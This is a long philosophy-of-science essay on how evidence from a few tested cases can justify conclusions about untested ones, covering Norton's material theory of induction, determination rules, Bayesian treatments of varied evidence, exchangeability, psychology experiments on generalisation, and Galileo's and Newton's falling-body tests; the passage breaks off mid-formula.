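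Defenders of Armstrong can also say that a permanent connection is the simpler hypothesis, because a temporary one needs an end date. But the claim that the connection has held so far doesn't specify an end date, and it leaves open whether the connection will ever end. Beebee compares it to explaining Liverpool's failure to score by the absence of an injured player, which is a good explanation even if nobody says when he will be back. John Foster objected that a law that lapsed at some moment would be inherently puzzling, since nothing seems to make one moment special. Beebee replies that a sceptic about induction has no reason to find change more puzzling than permanence. Pointing out that the permanent law predicts more won't persuade the sceptic either, because the sceptic doubts that we have grounds to believe any hypothesis that makes predictions.

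Beebee seems to be right about the sceptic, but someone who already trusts induction may still reasonably side with Foster about limits in time. Beebee discusses only those limits, but a connection might also hold only within a region, and Foster could say much the same about that. Copper that stopped conducting at a line on the map, with nothing else different on the other side, would be as puzzling as copper that stopped conducting on a particular date. Foster's reply does not work for every limit, though. A law that applied only to metals would not be odd, since metals differ from flesh in how they respond to heat, electricity and much else.

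The experimenter with her two balls therefore still has to choose between laws. The balls are bodies, but they are also small and made of metal. Perhaps being a body in a vacuum necessitates accelerating at g, or perhaps only being a metal body in a vacuum does. Either law would explain what she saw. Armstrong's theory explains why her test would bear on the elephant if the first were the law, but she cannot use the theory to find out whether it is.

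Beebee argues that Ellis's essences leave a similar gap. Jadeite and nephrite are chemically different but look so alike that both are called jade. Even if all members of a kind must behave the same way, someone who has tested only jadeite cannot assume that the next piece of jade is the same kind. Likewise, Europeans who had seen only European swans could not assume that swans elsewhere were the same kind.

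### Bismuth and wax

The chemist can tell the two sorts of jade apart because of what people have found out about minerals. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that specific facts of this sort license inductions, and that no universal rule does. He compares inferring that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do with inferring that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The first inference is so safe that chemistry textbooks give the melting points of elements after measurements on a few samples. The second is weak, although it has the same form.

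A universal rule of induction needs a condition that allows generalizing from samples of bismuth but not from samples of wax. The condition could be that the samples come from a uniform class, but Norton argues that "uniform" will mean only that enumerative induction works for the class unless the rule mentions facts about bismuth and wax. A rule that requires natural kinds has the same problem if people define natural kinds as the classes that support induction.

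Norton's solution is to look at the chemistry. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties. Any two pure pieces of bismuth consist of the same sort of atoms, normally packed in the same way, so they melt at the same temperature. Differences in shape or in which mine the pieces came from do not affect how strongly the atoms hold together.

"Wax", on the other hand, names various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Paraffin wax consists largely of chains of carbon atoms with hydrogen attached, and longer chains melt at higher temperatures. Pure chains of 20 carbon atoms melt at about 37°C and pure chains of 30 at about 66°C. Two samples of wax can therefore differ in chain length, and so in melting point. But someone who has melted one pure sample of the 30-carbon chains can generalise to other pure samples of them about as safely as she can with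 bismuth.

Norton calls the fact that licenses an induction its material postulate. It usually makes the conclusion probable, not certain. Samples of an element are generally uniform, for example, but sulphur has several solid forms that melt at different temperatures. Norton also denies that one postulate could license every induction, as Mill's principle of uniformity was meant to. The postulates differ from subject to subject, which he sums up as "all induction is local".

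In his 2021 book, Norton separates the question of which inductions are good from that of how anyone can know they are. A true licensing fact makes an induction good whether or not the investigator knows it. This avoids the difficulty Coffa's objection raised for relevance, since the naturalist of 1600 had no licence to generalise about swans, even if she could not have known that she lacked one.

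The book's main example is Marie Curie's work on radium. She recovered only a few decigrams of radium from several tons of ore residue, and in 1903 she described the crystals of radium chloride after seeing very few of them. Ten years later Ernest Rutherford stated her description as a general fact. About a century before Curie's work, the French mineralogist René Just Haüy had built a theory of crystals which implied that each substance has a single characteristic form. The theory has exceptions, such as calcium carbonate, which occurs both as calcite and as aragonite. Without such exceptions, a chemist could deduce the form of every sample of a substance from one.

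Curie's wording allowed for such exceptions. She reported that crystals of radium chloride look exactly like those of barium chloride. Chemists already knew that radium and barium behave very similarly, and that compounds with such similar chemistry form similar crystals. If radium chloride had a second crystal form, they could expect barium chloride to have one too, and the comparison would still hold.

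Haüy had come across a case where place seemed to matter. Crystals of a mineral called heavy spar split at angles that differed by three and a half degrees, depending on where they came from. Chemists eventually found that the crystals from Sicily were strontium sulphate and those from Derbyshire were barium sulphate. A crystal's place of origin was a sign of its substance, much as a swan's continent was a sign of its species.

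Norton thinks his theory also makes inductive risk easier to control. Nobody knows how to test whether enumerative induction is reliable in general. But a chemist who doubts that all samples of an element melt at the same temperature can melt several samples of a few more elements. If she finds an exception, such as sulphur, she can restrict the claim.

### What supports the licensing facts?

Chemists learned by induction that samples of an element are uniform, and by Norton's own account that induction also needed a fact to license it. Norton admitted in 2003 that this starts a regress, but he thought it less harmful than the regress that threatens a universal rule of induction. Someone who justifies such a rule by its past successes needs a second rule to do so, a third to justify the second, and so on, through arguments that no scientist has ever made. The regress of facts consists of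 ordinary scientific reasons, such as the measurements and theories that chemists would cite if asked why they believe that elements are uniform. Norton suggested that this regress might end at plain facts of experience, but he left the question open.

He gave a fuller reply in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024), where he denies that support has to form a hierarchy in which every fact rests on a more basic one. He compares a mature science to a structure of six rods and some cords. Three of the rods have one end on the table, the other three hang in the air, and no rod touches another. The structure stands because taut cords secure each rod at both ends, although it looks as if each rod must hang from a higher one, which would require infinitely many rods.

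Facts that support one another in this way form circles, and Norton argues that a circle is not always a fault. Some circles lead to contradictions and others leave a theory's content undetermined, but he thinks those in a mature science do neither. For example, chemists use melting points to check whether a sample is pure, and they need pure samples to measure melting points. This circle is harmless because they can also check purity in other ways, such as measuring density or heating the sample and examining the light it gives off.

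Norton's account is persuasive for modern chemistry, where an error would require many independent measurements to be wrong together, but less so for the beginnings of a science. Norton remarks that before Lavoisier's work in the late eighteenth century, it was hard to know which properties would be the same in all samples of a substance. People who melted bismuth before then presumably expected the next piece to melt in much the same way. Norton can say that their inference was good because of a fact they did not know. But if it was also reasonable for them to make that inference, something other than that fact must have made it reasonable.

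*Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* describes an objection of this sort that Richard Dawid based on one of Norton's thought experiments. A particle rests on top of a perfectly smooth dome of a particular shape. Norton showed that Newtonian physics allows the particle to stay there for any length of time and then slide off in any direction, and assigns no probabilities to these outcomes. If the particle slid off after 16.8 seconds in each of 20,000 trials, nearly everyone would expect it to do so in the next trial, although nothing in the physics favours that figure.

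Norton answered that physicists would probably change their theory, and that the new theory would license the prediction. If they remained certain that the old theory was complete, the trials would give them no reason to expect anything, just as a gambler who is certain that roulette spins are independent should not expect black just because it has come up many times in a row. The paper defends Norton's theory differently and finds his first answer inadequate, because the old theory made such a regular result no less likely than other results. It seems right that the trials would not refute the old theory. But even if Dawid's example shows that some inductions need no local fact, it does not help with the elephant, because the next trial on the dome differs from the earlier ones in little but its date.

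### When one case is enough

Although Norton rejects universal rules of induction, the facts that license inductions often have a common form. Davies and Russell (1987) worked out this form for artificial intelligence in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*. They wanted a strategy that would let a computer draw conclusions by analogy only when it should. Someone who argues by analogy notices that a target case shares property P with a familiar case and concludes that it also shares property Q. The argument needs a further premise connecting P with Q, which Davies and Russell called a determination rule.

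A determination rule states that the value of one variable fixes the value of another. In its simplest form, P determines Q if

for all x and y, if P(x) = P(y), then Q(x) = Q(y).

Here P(x) might be the element of which a sample x consists, and Q(x) its melting point. The inference about bismuth then goes as follows:

1. Any two samples of the same element have the same melting point.
2. This sample is bismuth, and it melts at 271°C.
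3. That sample is bismuth.
4. Therefore, that sample melts at 271°C.

The argument is deductively valid, although nobody has melted more than one piece of bismuth. Davies and Russell describe their rule as a generalisation of the dependencies that database designers use, such as a customer's number determining the customer's name. Goodman's overhypothesis that each metal has one melting point and the strict version of Haüy's principle are both determination rules.

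The first premise does not mention bismuth or 271°C, so the measurement in the second is still needed. Davies (1988), in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*, sets two requirements for background knowledge in arguments like this. It must justify the conclusion, and it must not make the observed case redundant. The premise that all bismuth melts at 271°C would justify the conclusion but make the observed case redundant, because anyone who knew it would not need to measure a sample.

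The first premise is strictly false, because of sulphur. A chemist can correct it by adding variables, so that element, crystal form and pressure together determine the melting point. The corrected rule is safer but applies to fewer pairs of cases, since the tested and target samples must match in all three respects. For relationships that only usually hold, Davies defined a statistical counterpart of determination called uniformity, which is roughly the chance that two things that match in P also match in Q. If nine-tenths of the birds in a species are white and the rest are grey, two birds picked at random match in colour with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

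Determination rules also make it fairly clear what a relevant difference is. If certain variables determine Q, then two things that match in all of those variables have the same Q, however much they differ in other ways.

| Property Q | What determines it | Tested case | Target case | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting point | element, crystal form, pressure | piece of bismuth | another piece of bismuth | yes |
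| Direction of travel | which bus one is sitting on | passenger | another passenger | yes |
| Plumage colour | species, for the most part | European swan | Australian swan | no |
| Acceleration in a vacuum | place | iron ball | elephant | yes |
| Terminal speed in air | mass, shape, area, air density, place | iron ball | elephant | no |

Someone can know that the five variables in the last row determine terminal speed without knowing the formula that combines them, so she can tell which differences are relevant in this sense without already knowing the law. If the tested and target cases differ in any of these variables, though, she can infer nothing from the rule. Their terminal speeds may still be the same, because a heavier body may also present a larger area to the air.

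A determination rule is itself a generalisation, and people have to learn it from cases. One pair that matches in P but differs in Q refutes it. To support it, an investigator needs pairs that match in both P and Q but differ in other ways. A thousand pieces of bismuth that melt at the same temperature provide many such pairs, but they all concern bismuth, and the rule covers every element. Some rules are true but useless. If no two banknotes share a serial number, a note's number determines every property it has, but for the same reason nobody can use the rule to learn about one note from another.

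Goodman's puzzle also applies to rules about which properties determine others. Up to the date t, all the evidence that a gem's kind determines whether it is green is equally evidence that its kind determines whether it is grue, yet the two rules lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after t. Similarly, if an iron ball and a brass ball land together, the result fits the rule that place alone determines acceleration in a vacuum. If that rule is true, an experimenter can infer from one drop of one ball how an elephant would fall in the same place. But the result fits equally well with a weaker rule, that acceleration depends on place and on whether the body is metal, and she can't use that rule to infer anything about elephants from the balls.

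## How much does variety among the tests add?

The iron ball and the brass ball landed together. Two rules fit this result, but only one of them extends it to an elephant. The experimenter could drop the brass ball again or look for a wooden one, and nearly everyone would tell her to look for the wooden one. Probability theory can explain why this is good advice and roughly how much she would gain by taking it, but the oldest formula for the purpose cannot, because it only counts successful tests.

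### Laplace's rule and Carnap's zero

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that an event will happen again if it has happened in all n trials so far and we know nothing else about it. His answer, the rule of succession, is a probability of

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance p of success, and that before the first trial all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally probable. The probability of n successes in a row is then the average of pⁿ over those values, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability of n + 1 successes in a row is 1/(n + 2), and dividing the second figure by the first gives the rule.

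After two successes, the rule gives a probability of 3/4 that the next case will also be a success. If the experimenter counts each ball as a success, she should therefore give a probability of 3/4 that the elephant will fall as the balls did. After ten bus passengers who share a property, the rule gives 11/12 that the eleventh will share it, whether the property is moving northward or having a prime-numbered birthday. After a thousand white European swans, it gives 1,001/1,002 that the next swan will be white, whether that swan is in Australia or Denmark.

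Laplace knew that people usually know more than how many times something has happened. He took recorded history to cover 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and from that number alone put the odds on another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1. But he added that the odds are far higher for someone who understands what produces the days and seasons.

The rule also makes general laws very improbable. After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next m trials all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After a thousand white swans, the chance that the next thousand are all white is only about a half, and as m grows the chance falls towards zero. Carnap ran into this result when he tried to build an inductive logic, in which rules about the language used to state a hypothesis and its evidence would determine how probable the evidence makes the hypothesis. In the system he favoured in *Logical Foundations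 of Probability* (1950), a law about infinitely many things has probability zero however much evidence supports it. He replied that nobody needs the law itself. An engineer who relies on a law of mechanics is betting only that it will hold for the bridge she is building.

That may be enough for engineers, but the experimenter wants to know whether her tests favour a law about all bodies over a law about metals. If both laws start with probability zero, she cannot find this out.

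### A wooden ball and a second brass one

She can avoid this problem by giving a few rival hypotheses definite probabilities before she tests them. For example, she might give 0.4 to the hypothesis that all bodies fall at the same rate in a vacuum, 0.3 to the hypothesis that all metals do but every other material has its own rate, and 0.3 to the hypothesis that every material, including each metal, has its own rate.

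She now drops the brass ball beside the iron one and they land together. The first two hypotheses imply this result, so its probability under each of them, called the likelihood, is 1. If every material had its own rate, iron and brass could still agree by coincidence to within the accuracy of her measurements, and she puts the chance of that at 0.1. Using Bayes's theorem, she multiplies each hypothesis's probability by its likelihood, which gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.03, and then divides each product by their total, 0.73, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

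| | All bodies fall alike | Only metals do | Each material has its own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood of a brass ball matching iron | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Probability after the brass ball | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood of a second brass ball matching | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability after the second brass ball | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood of a wooden ball matching | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
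| Probability after the wooden ball | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Dropping the second brass ball doesn't change the probabilities, because all three hypotheses imply that it will fall like the first. Seeing the wooden ball fall the same way raises the probability that all bodies fall alike from 0.55 to 0.92.

To get the probability that the elephant lands at the same time as the iron ball, she adds the probability that all bodies fall alike to a tenth of the remaining probability, since flesh might match iron by coincidence. The result is 0.46 at the start, 0.59 after the brass ball and 0.93 after the wooden one.

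If she had instead gone on testing metals, such as lead, copper and tin, she would soon have eliminated the third hypothesis, but the probabilities of the first two would have stayed in the ratio of 4 to 3. However many metals she tried, the probability that all bodies fall alike would never have risen above 4/7, or about 0.57. If she had skipped the brass ball and compared only iron and wood, that probability would have reached 0.87.

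A test changes the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses only if its result is more likely on one of them than on the other:

P(A | E)/P(B | E) = P(A)/P(B) × P(E | A)/P(E | B).

Variety is valuable when it separates hypotheses that still have an appreciable probability and disagree about the target case, so the useful tests depend on which hypotheses those are. The experimenter may also suspect that lifeless bodies all fall alike but living ones do not. If she gives this a probability of 0.1, leaving 0.3 for the hypothesis that all bodies fall alike, the wooden ball cannot separate the two. After the tests with the brass and wooden balls, the first has a probability of 0.23 and the second 0.69. To separate them, she would have to drop something alive, such as a beetle. If it landed with the iron ball, the probability that all bodies fall alike would rise to 0.96.

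### Keynes and Horwich on what a new case contributes

John Maynard Keynes had reached a similar view in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), though without calculations like these. He called the properties that all the examined cases share the positive analogy, and the properties in which they differ the negative analogy. The iron and brass balls are all metal, small, round and lifeless, but they differ in colour and composition. Keynes thought a new case strengthens a generalisation by increasing the negative analogy, which leaves fewer shared properties that might be the real reason for the result. He thought the number of cases matters only because another case will probably differ from the earlier ones in some way that nobody has noticed.

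Keynes thought the hundred trials of eggs that puzzled Hume were too similar. In his view, Hume should have tried eggs from the town and the country, in January and in June. Hume might then have found that eggs which look alike can be good or bad.

Keynes treated differences of time and place alone as irrelevant, and he took this to be what the uniformity of nature means. He also saw that instances can raise the probability of a generalisation only if it has some probability to begin with. He suggested that it would have some if the many properties of things all came from a limited number of underlying ones, but he could defend that assumption only tentatively.

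Increasing the negative analogy does not always help, since repeating a test under a different phase of the moon, as in Hempel's example, also increases it. Paul Horwich addressed this problem in *Probability and Evidence* (1982) by arguing that evidence is diverse to the extent that it rules out plausible alternatives. Background assumptions matter, as Hempel had said, because they determine which alternatives are plausible.

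Horwich's account seems right, but it depends heavily on the initial probabilities. After her tests, the experimenter might think of the hypothesis that only metals and wood fall alike, which fits every result as well as the hypothesis that all bodies do. If it started with a probability of 0.001, against 0.4 for its rival, it is still 400 times less probable after the tests, just as examining emeralds before t leaves the ratio between the probabilities of the "green" and "grue" hypotheses unchanged. She may have good reasons for such a low initial probability, but they did not come from these tests.

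### When a second instrument helps less

The second brass ball was worthless partly because the experimenter was certain that she had seen the first result correctly. Real instruments can go wrong, and Hartmann and Bovens (2001) proved in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* that agreement between two independent instruments is then sometimes worth no more than two agreeing readings from one.

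A simplified version of their argument shows why. An experimenter wants to know whether a wooden ball and an iron ball land together, and she gives this a probability of 0.5. She has two second-hand timers. A working timer lights a lamp if and only if the balls land together. A broken one lights the lamp at random in one drop out of five. Each timer has only a 0.2 probability of working.

If she drops the balls twice with the same timer, the probability of two lights is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.232 if the balls land together, and 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032 if they do not. Two lights therefore raise her probability that they land together from 0.5 to 0.88. If she uses a different timer for each drop, the probabilities of two lights are 0.36² and 0.16², and two lights raise her probability only to 0.84.

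The single timer does better because a broken timer seldom lights the lamp twice in a row. Two lights raise the probability that this timer works from 0.2 to 0.76. With two timers, each has lit its lamp only once, so the probability that a given one works rises only to 0.46. Two timers do better if each is likely to work to begin with. If that initial probability is 0.8, two lights from one timer give 0.990 and one light from each of two timers gives 0.998.

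The result depends on how instruments fail. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that an unreliable source is often biased rather than random. If one broken timer in five has a lamp that is always on, and the other broken ones never light, a second light from the same timer adds nothing to the first. Two lights from one timer then give a probability of only 0.69, while one light from each of two timers still gives 0.84. But Claveau also found that once sources can be partly independent, more independence does not always mean more support. Claveau and Grenier later found such failures even where the sources are probably reliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that Claveau's model, like the earlier one, assumes an unreliable instrument gives no relevant information at all, although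 most poor instruments give some.

These results concern variety among instruments. A second brass ball is still less informative than a wooden one, because the hypothesis about all bodies and the hypothesis about metals give the same probability to any reading from a brass ball, whatever the state of the timer. Brass balls can still help check the timer. All three hypotheses predict that two identical ones will land together, so if the lamp stays dark, the timer is probably at fault. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, count such calibration as one of several ways to learn more from a doubtful instrument, alongside repeating a measurement and testing other consequences of the hypothesis.

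### Which cases count as interchangeable?

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti found an exact way to state which differences a person treats as relevant. Cases are exchangeable for someone if swapping them would make no difference to her probabilities, so that only the number of successes matters. If she treats three swans as exchangeable, she gives the same probability to white-white-black, white-black-white and black-white-white. (On Laplace's assumptions, it is 1/12 for each.)

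De Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless series of cases as exchangeable must reason as if each case had the same unknown chance of success, with her own probabilities for the possible values of that chance. Laplace's rule follows if she thinks all the values equally probable. Anyone who applies the rule to swans everywhere therefore assumes that a swan's continent is irrelevant to its colour.

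Someone who doubts that all the cases are exchangeable can sort them into types and treat them as exchangeable within a type but not between types. De Finetti called this partial exchangeability and illustrated it with coins. Tosses of one coin are good evidence about another that looks the same, but may be little or no evidence about one that looks quite different, and there are many degrees in between.

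We can treat the swans the same way. A naturalist thinks there is an even chance that the proportion of white swans is the same in Australia as in Europe. If the proportions differ, she thinks she can't learn anything about the Australian one from the European one. She starts with Laplace's assumption that all values of each unknown proportion are equally probable.

| What the naturalist has seen | Next European swan is white | Next Australian swan is white |
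|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 white European swans | 0.999 | 0.75 |
| 1,000,000 white European swans | 0.999999 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 white European swans and 1 white Australian swan | 0.999 | 0.89 |

The European swans bring the Australian figure close to 0.75 but can never raise it above that, because they are no evidence about whether the two proportions are the same. One white Australian swan raises the figure more than the extra 999,000 European ones do. If that swan had been black, she would have been almost certain that the proportions differ.

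Treating cases as exchangeable for one predicate also limits what a person can think about other predicates. Consider three emeralds, each either green or blue. The first two are examined before t and the third is not. If all three are green, they are grue, grue and not grue. If the first is green and the other two are blue, they are grue, not grue and grue. Both sequences contain two grue stones, so someone who treats the stones as exchangeable for "grue" must find them equally probable. But someone who uses Laplace's assumptions for "green" gives the first sequence a probability of 1/4 and the second 1/12, so she cannot treat the stones as exchangeable for both predicates. De Finetti's theory does not determine which predicate she should choose.

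De Finetti would not have considered this a defect. He regarded probabilities as a person's opinions, and the theory requires only that those opinions be consistent with one another. A European in 1600 who treated all swans as exchangeable was mistaken about swans but broke no rule of probability.

### Learning how much things vary

The naturalist's even chance that the two continents agree was simply assumed. Mill thought people could do better by drawing on their experience of how much colour varies in other animals. Goodman's overhypotheses are generalisations of the kind Mill had in mind. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) explains how somebody could learn an overhypothesis from experience.

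Goodman gives the example of someone who has a stack of bags of marbles and empties several of them. Some contain only black marbles and others only white ones, but none contains both. She then draws one black marble from a new bag. From that marble alone, she could infer little about the rest of the bag. But since every earlier bag was uniform in colour, she can reasonably conclude that all the marbles in this one are black.

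In the model of Kemp and colleagues, each bag has an unknown proportion of black marbles. Two further unknowns describe the whole stack. One, β, is the average proportion of black marbles across the bags. The other, α, is low if each bag tends to be nearly uniform and high if each bag contains about the same mixture as the stack. For given values of α and β, if k of the n marbles drawn so far from a bag are black, the probability that the next one is black is

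(k + αβ)/(n + α).

With β at 0.5 and α at 0.1, the probability that the next marble is black is 0.95 after one black marble. With β at 0.25 and α at 10, it is only 0.32 after one black marble and 0.75 even after twenty in a row. Laplace's rule sets β to 0.5 and α to 2. In 1952 Carnap published a range of inductive methods that differ in a number that plays the same role as α, and he left the investigator to choose its value. Kemp and colleagues instead infer α by applying Bayes's theorem to α and β as well as to the contents of each bag.

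Kemp and colleagues also tried the model on imaginary tribes in place of bags, with 20 observed people from each of 20 tribes. In half the tribes everyone was brown, and in the other half everyone was white. The model inferred a low α for skin colour, and after one brown member of a new tribe it predicted that most of the tribe would be brown. Obesity rates were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, each in a quarter of the tribes. The model inferred a high α for obesity, and it predicted that most members of a new tribe were obese only after observing many obese members. In a version with α and β fixed in advance, the first 20 tribes made no difference to predictions about the next.

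This explains well how one instance can be enough for Mill's chemist. Earlier chemists examined many substances and found each of them uniform in most of its properties, so she has in effect emptied many bags. It also shows where she needs variety. She would learn almost everything about one bag from a thousand of its marbles, but much less about whether bags in general are uniform. For that she needs several bags, though she may need only a few marbles from each. Davies and Russell's determination rules are the extreme case in which every bag is perfectly uniform.

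Kemp and colleagues also applied their approach to how children learn words. Children come to expect things with the same name, such as cups, to have the same shape but perhaps different colours. Earlier experiments had shown that laboratory training can give them this expectation sooner than usual, which suggests that they learn it from the words they already know.

Learning α also requires assumptions. Kemp and colleagues start with a mild expectation that bags are uniform, and they accept that some overhypotheses must be innate. They suggest adding levels until the assumptions at the top are simple enough to be plausibly innate. The learner must also assume that the new bag belongs to the same stack as the old ones. A chemist can assume with some confidence that a new element belongs with the elements already tested. The experimenter who has tested only metals can't assume the same of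 flesh, because she is trying to find out whether flesh belongs with iron and brass.

### One islander and one piece of metal

The tribes in that simulation come from an experiment that the psychologist Richard Nisbett and colleagues published in 1983. They quoted Mill's question about single instances and proposed that the answer depends largely on people's beliefs about how variable things are. To test this, they asked 46 University of Michigan students, most of whom had never taken a statistics course, to imagine exploring a little-known island in the Pacific.

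The island had an unfamiliar bird called the shreeble, a tribe called the Barratos, and a rare element called floridium. Some students read about one example of each, others about three, and others about twenty. All the examples had the property in question, and the students estimated what percentage of all such birds, tribesmen or samples would have it.

Told that one sample of floridium conducted electricity, students most often estimated that 100% of floridium does. After hearing of one brown tribesman, most concluded that all the men of the tribe were brown. They were much more cautious about obesity, and their estimates rose significantly with the number of obese men. They gave lower estimates after twenty obese men, twenty blue shreebles or twenty nesting shreebles than after one sample of floridium or one brown man.

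The students also explained their estimates. Some said that things of that kind are alike in the property, some said that they vary, and the rest gave other reasons. The table gives the average estimates of the first two groups, with all three sample sizes combined.

| Property | Students who said such things are alike | Their average estimate | Students who said such things vary | Their average estimate |
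|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 98% | 8 | 82% |
| Floridium burns with a green flame | 31 | 97% | 6 | 82% |
| Barratos men are brown | 31 | 98% | 8 | 80% |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus trees | 8 | 96% | 19 | 78% |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 | 95% | 22 | 75% |
| Barratos men are obese | 5 | 79% | 31 | 53% |

The students treated the same man as good evidence about his tribe's colour but poor evidence about its weight, so they were not simply judging how typical he was. But people who generalise readily for some other reason might afterwards claim that things of that kind are alike, so Nisbett and colleagues tried to change what people believed about variability. In a second experiment, they showed 115 Michigan students videotapes of young men making choices, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music, and asked how many of 100 other participants had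 chosen the same way. Before watching, half of the students listed the most common subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university in question, to remind them how similar its students are. This group generalised more from the man on the tape, though the effect came mostly from those judging their own university.

### When varied samples do not count for more

Nisbett's students had only uniform samples, but other psychologists have asked whether people prefer varied ones. Suppose jaguars and leopards share one unfamiliar protein, and jaguars and mice share another. American students usually think the second protein is more likely to occur in all mammals, because jaguars and mice together resemble a wider range of mammals.

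López and colleagues (1997) tested whether this holds elsewhere by comparing University of Michigan students with Itza' Maya, who live in the rainforest of northern Guatemala and know its animals well. As Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996) explain in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, each participant first sorted cards naming local mammals into groups that belong together by nature. The researchers used these groups to write problems, each with one similar pair and one dissimilar pair. A Michigan student might learn that wolves and deer had one disease and wolves and coyotes another, and then say which disease all the other mammals on an island were more likely to have.

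The Michigan students chose the disease of the dissimilar pair 96% of the time. The Itza' chose it only 35% of the time, which is less often than if they had guessed. (Coley, Shafto and colleagues, in *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*, give the figure as 38%.)

The Itza' did understand the value of a varied sample. When asked how they would check several bags of corn by looking at only two cobs, they preferred taking one cob from each of two bags to taking both from the same bag. They were also willing to reason about imaginary diseases. The difference was in their knowledge of animals. One woman had to choose between a disease of rats and mice and a disease of tapirs and squirrels. She chose the first, explaining that tapirs and squirrels would probably have caught theirs from something like a bat bite, whereas rats and mice live close enough together to pass a disease to each other.

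Her answer fits Horwich's account well. She saw a plausible alternative to the hypothesis that the disease infects mammals generally: something could have carried it to two unrelated animals separately. A dissimilar pair did not rule out this alternative and may even have suggested it. The Michigan students knew little about how these animals live, so they relied mostly on the animals' general resemblance.

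Experts in the United States sometimes reason like the Itza'. The same researchers gave similar problems about tree diseases to people around Chicago who had worked with trees for at least ten years. Taxonomists chose the dissimilar pair 86% of the time and landscapers 71%, but park maintenance workers only 27%. One problem compared a disease of two kinds of birch with a disease of a pine and a willow. Nearly all the maintenance workers thought the birch disease would affect more other trees, often because birches catch diseases easily and people plant them everywhere. So the difference between the Itza' and the students is not simply one between Maya and Americans. Expertise by itself does not make people ignore variety either, since the taxonomists usually chose the dissimilar pair. The researchers could not fully explain why the groups of experts differed.

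Psychologists had established the preference for varied samples mainly by testing American students. In *The Native Mind*, Medin and Atran conclude that results from such commonly tested groups often don't hold for people in general.

Experts may also use a different kind of resemblance for each property. Coley, Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment in which commercial fishermen and students learned that two sea creatures shared either an unspecified property or a disease, and then said which other creatures would have it. The students relied on general resemblance in both cases. The fishermen did so for the unspecified property, but they expected the disease to spread from prey to predator, and not from predator to prey.

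## How did physicists get from a few materials to every body?

Varying a test helps only if the experimenters know what to vary. Over nearly four centuries, physicists have compared lead with cork, gold with wood, and titanium with platinum to find out whether all bodies fall alike. At first they had little reason to prefer one pair of materials to another, but in 1986 a rival hypothesis gave them a reason.

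### Galileo's joined stones

Galileo thought he could establish part of the conclusion without any experiment. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), his spokesman Salviati attacks Aristotle's view that heavier bodies fall faster. He imagines a large stone that falls with a speed of eight and a smaller one that falls with a speed of four. If someone ties them together, the slow stone should hold back the fast one, so the pair should fall at less than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so on Aristotle's view it should fall at more than eight. Salviati concludes that large and small stones fall at the same speed.

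According to Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies*, the argument has a hidden assumption. Aristotle can ask whether the tied stones are one body or two. If they are one, that body has a single natural speed, above eight, and contains no slower body to hold it back. If they are two, they do slow each other down, but then nothing has their combined weight. Schrenk admits that this defence looks artificial. The philosopher Simon Blackburn imagines a dumb-bell whose connecting rod gets thinner until it breaks, and finds it incredible that the final break could change the speed dramatically. Schrenk agrees, but thinks we know this from experience rather than logic.

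Even a successful refutation of Aristotle would show only that some bodies don't follow his rule. To conclude that all bodies fall at the same speed, Schrenk says, Galileo would have to use the same argument against the view that lighter bodies fall faster, and then assume that nature fixes the speed of every body in the same way. Someone who doubts that elephants fall like iron is doubting that assumption.

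The argument also doesn't rule out differences between materials. Suppose that in a vacuum metal accelerated at g and flesh at half of g. An elephant tied to an iron weight of the same mass would accelerate at three-quarters of g. There is no contradiction in the pair falling more slowly than the iron alone and faster than the elephant alone. Galileo seems to have seen this limitation, because Salviati claims equal speeds only for bodies of the same material, or at least the same density.

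For different materials, Galileo relied on observation. Gold sinks in mercury, but lead floats. In water, he wrote, a marble egg sinks a hundred times faster than a hen's egg, but after falling 20 cubits (about 10 metres) in air it is ahead by less than four finger-breadths. The differences in speed shrink as the medium gets thinner, and Galileo thought it highly probable that they would disappear in a vacuum, which he had no way of producing. He was extending a concomitant variation beyond the range he could test, so a small difference might have remained.

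He looked for one by hanging a ball of lead and a much lighter ball of cork on equal threads. He reported that they kept in step for a thousand swings, even when the lead swung through 50 degrees and the cork through only 5. This must be an exaggeration, because a pendulum takes about 1% longer to swing through 50 degrees than through 5, so the lead would have been a whole swing behind after a hundred. But the method is good when the arcs are equal.

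### Newton's boxes

Isaac Newton described a pendulum experiment in the *Principia* (1687). He hung two equal round wooden boxes on threads 11 feet long, filled one with wood and fixed an equal weight of gold inside the other. The pendulums had the same weight and shape and met the same air resistance, so they differed only in what the boxes contained. They swung side by side in step for a long time. Newton got the same result with silver, lead, glass, sand, common salt, water and wheat, and said that he would have noticed a difference of less than one part in a thousand.

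What he compared was two sorts of mass. A body's inertial mass mᵢ measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass m_g measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Bodies fall alike in a vacuum if the ratio of the two is the same for all of them. A pendulum of length L that swings through a small arc takes a time

T = 2π√(mᵢL/m_g g)

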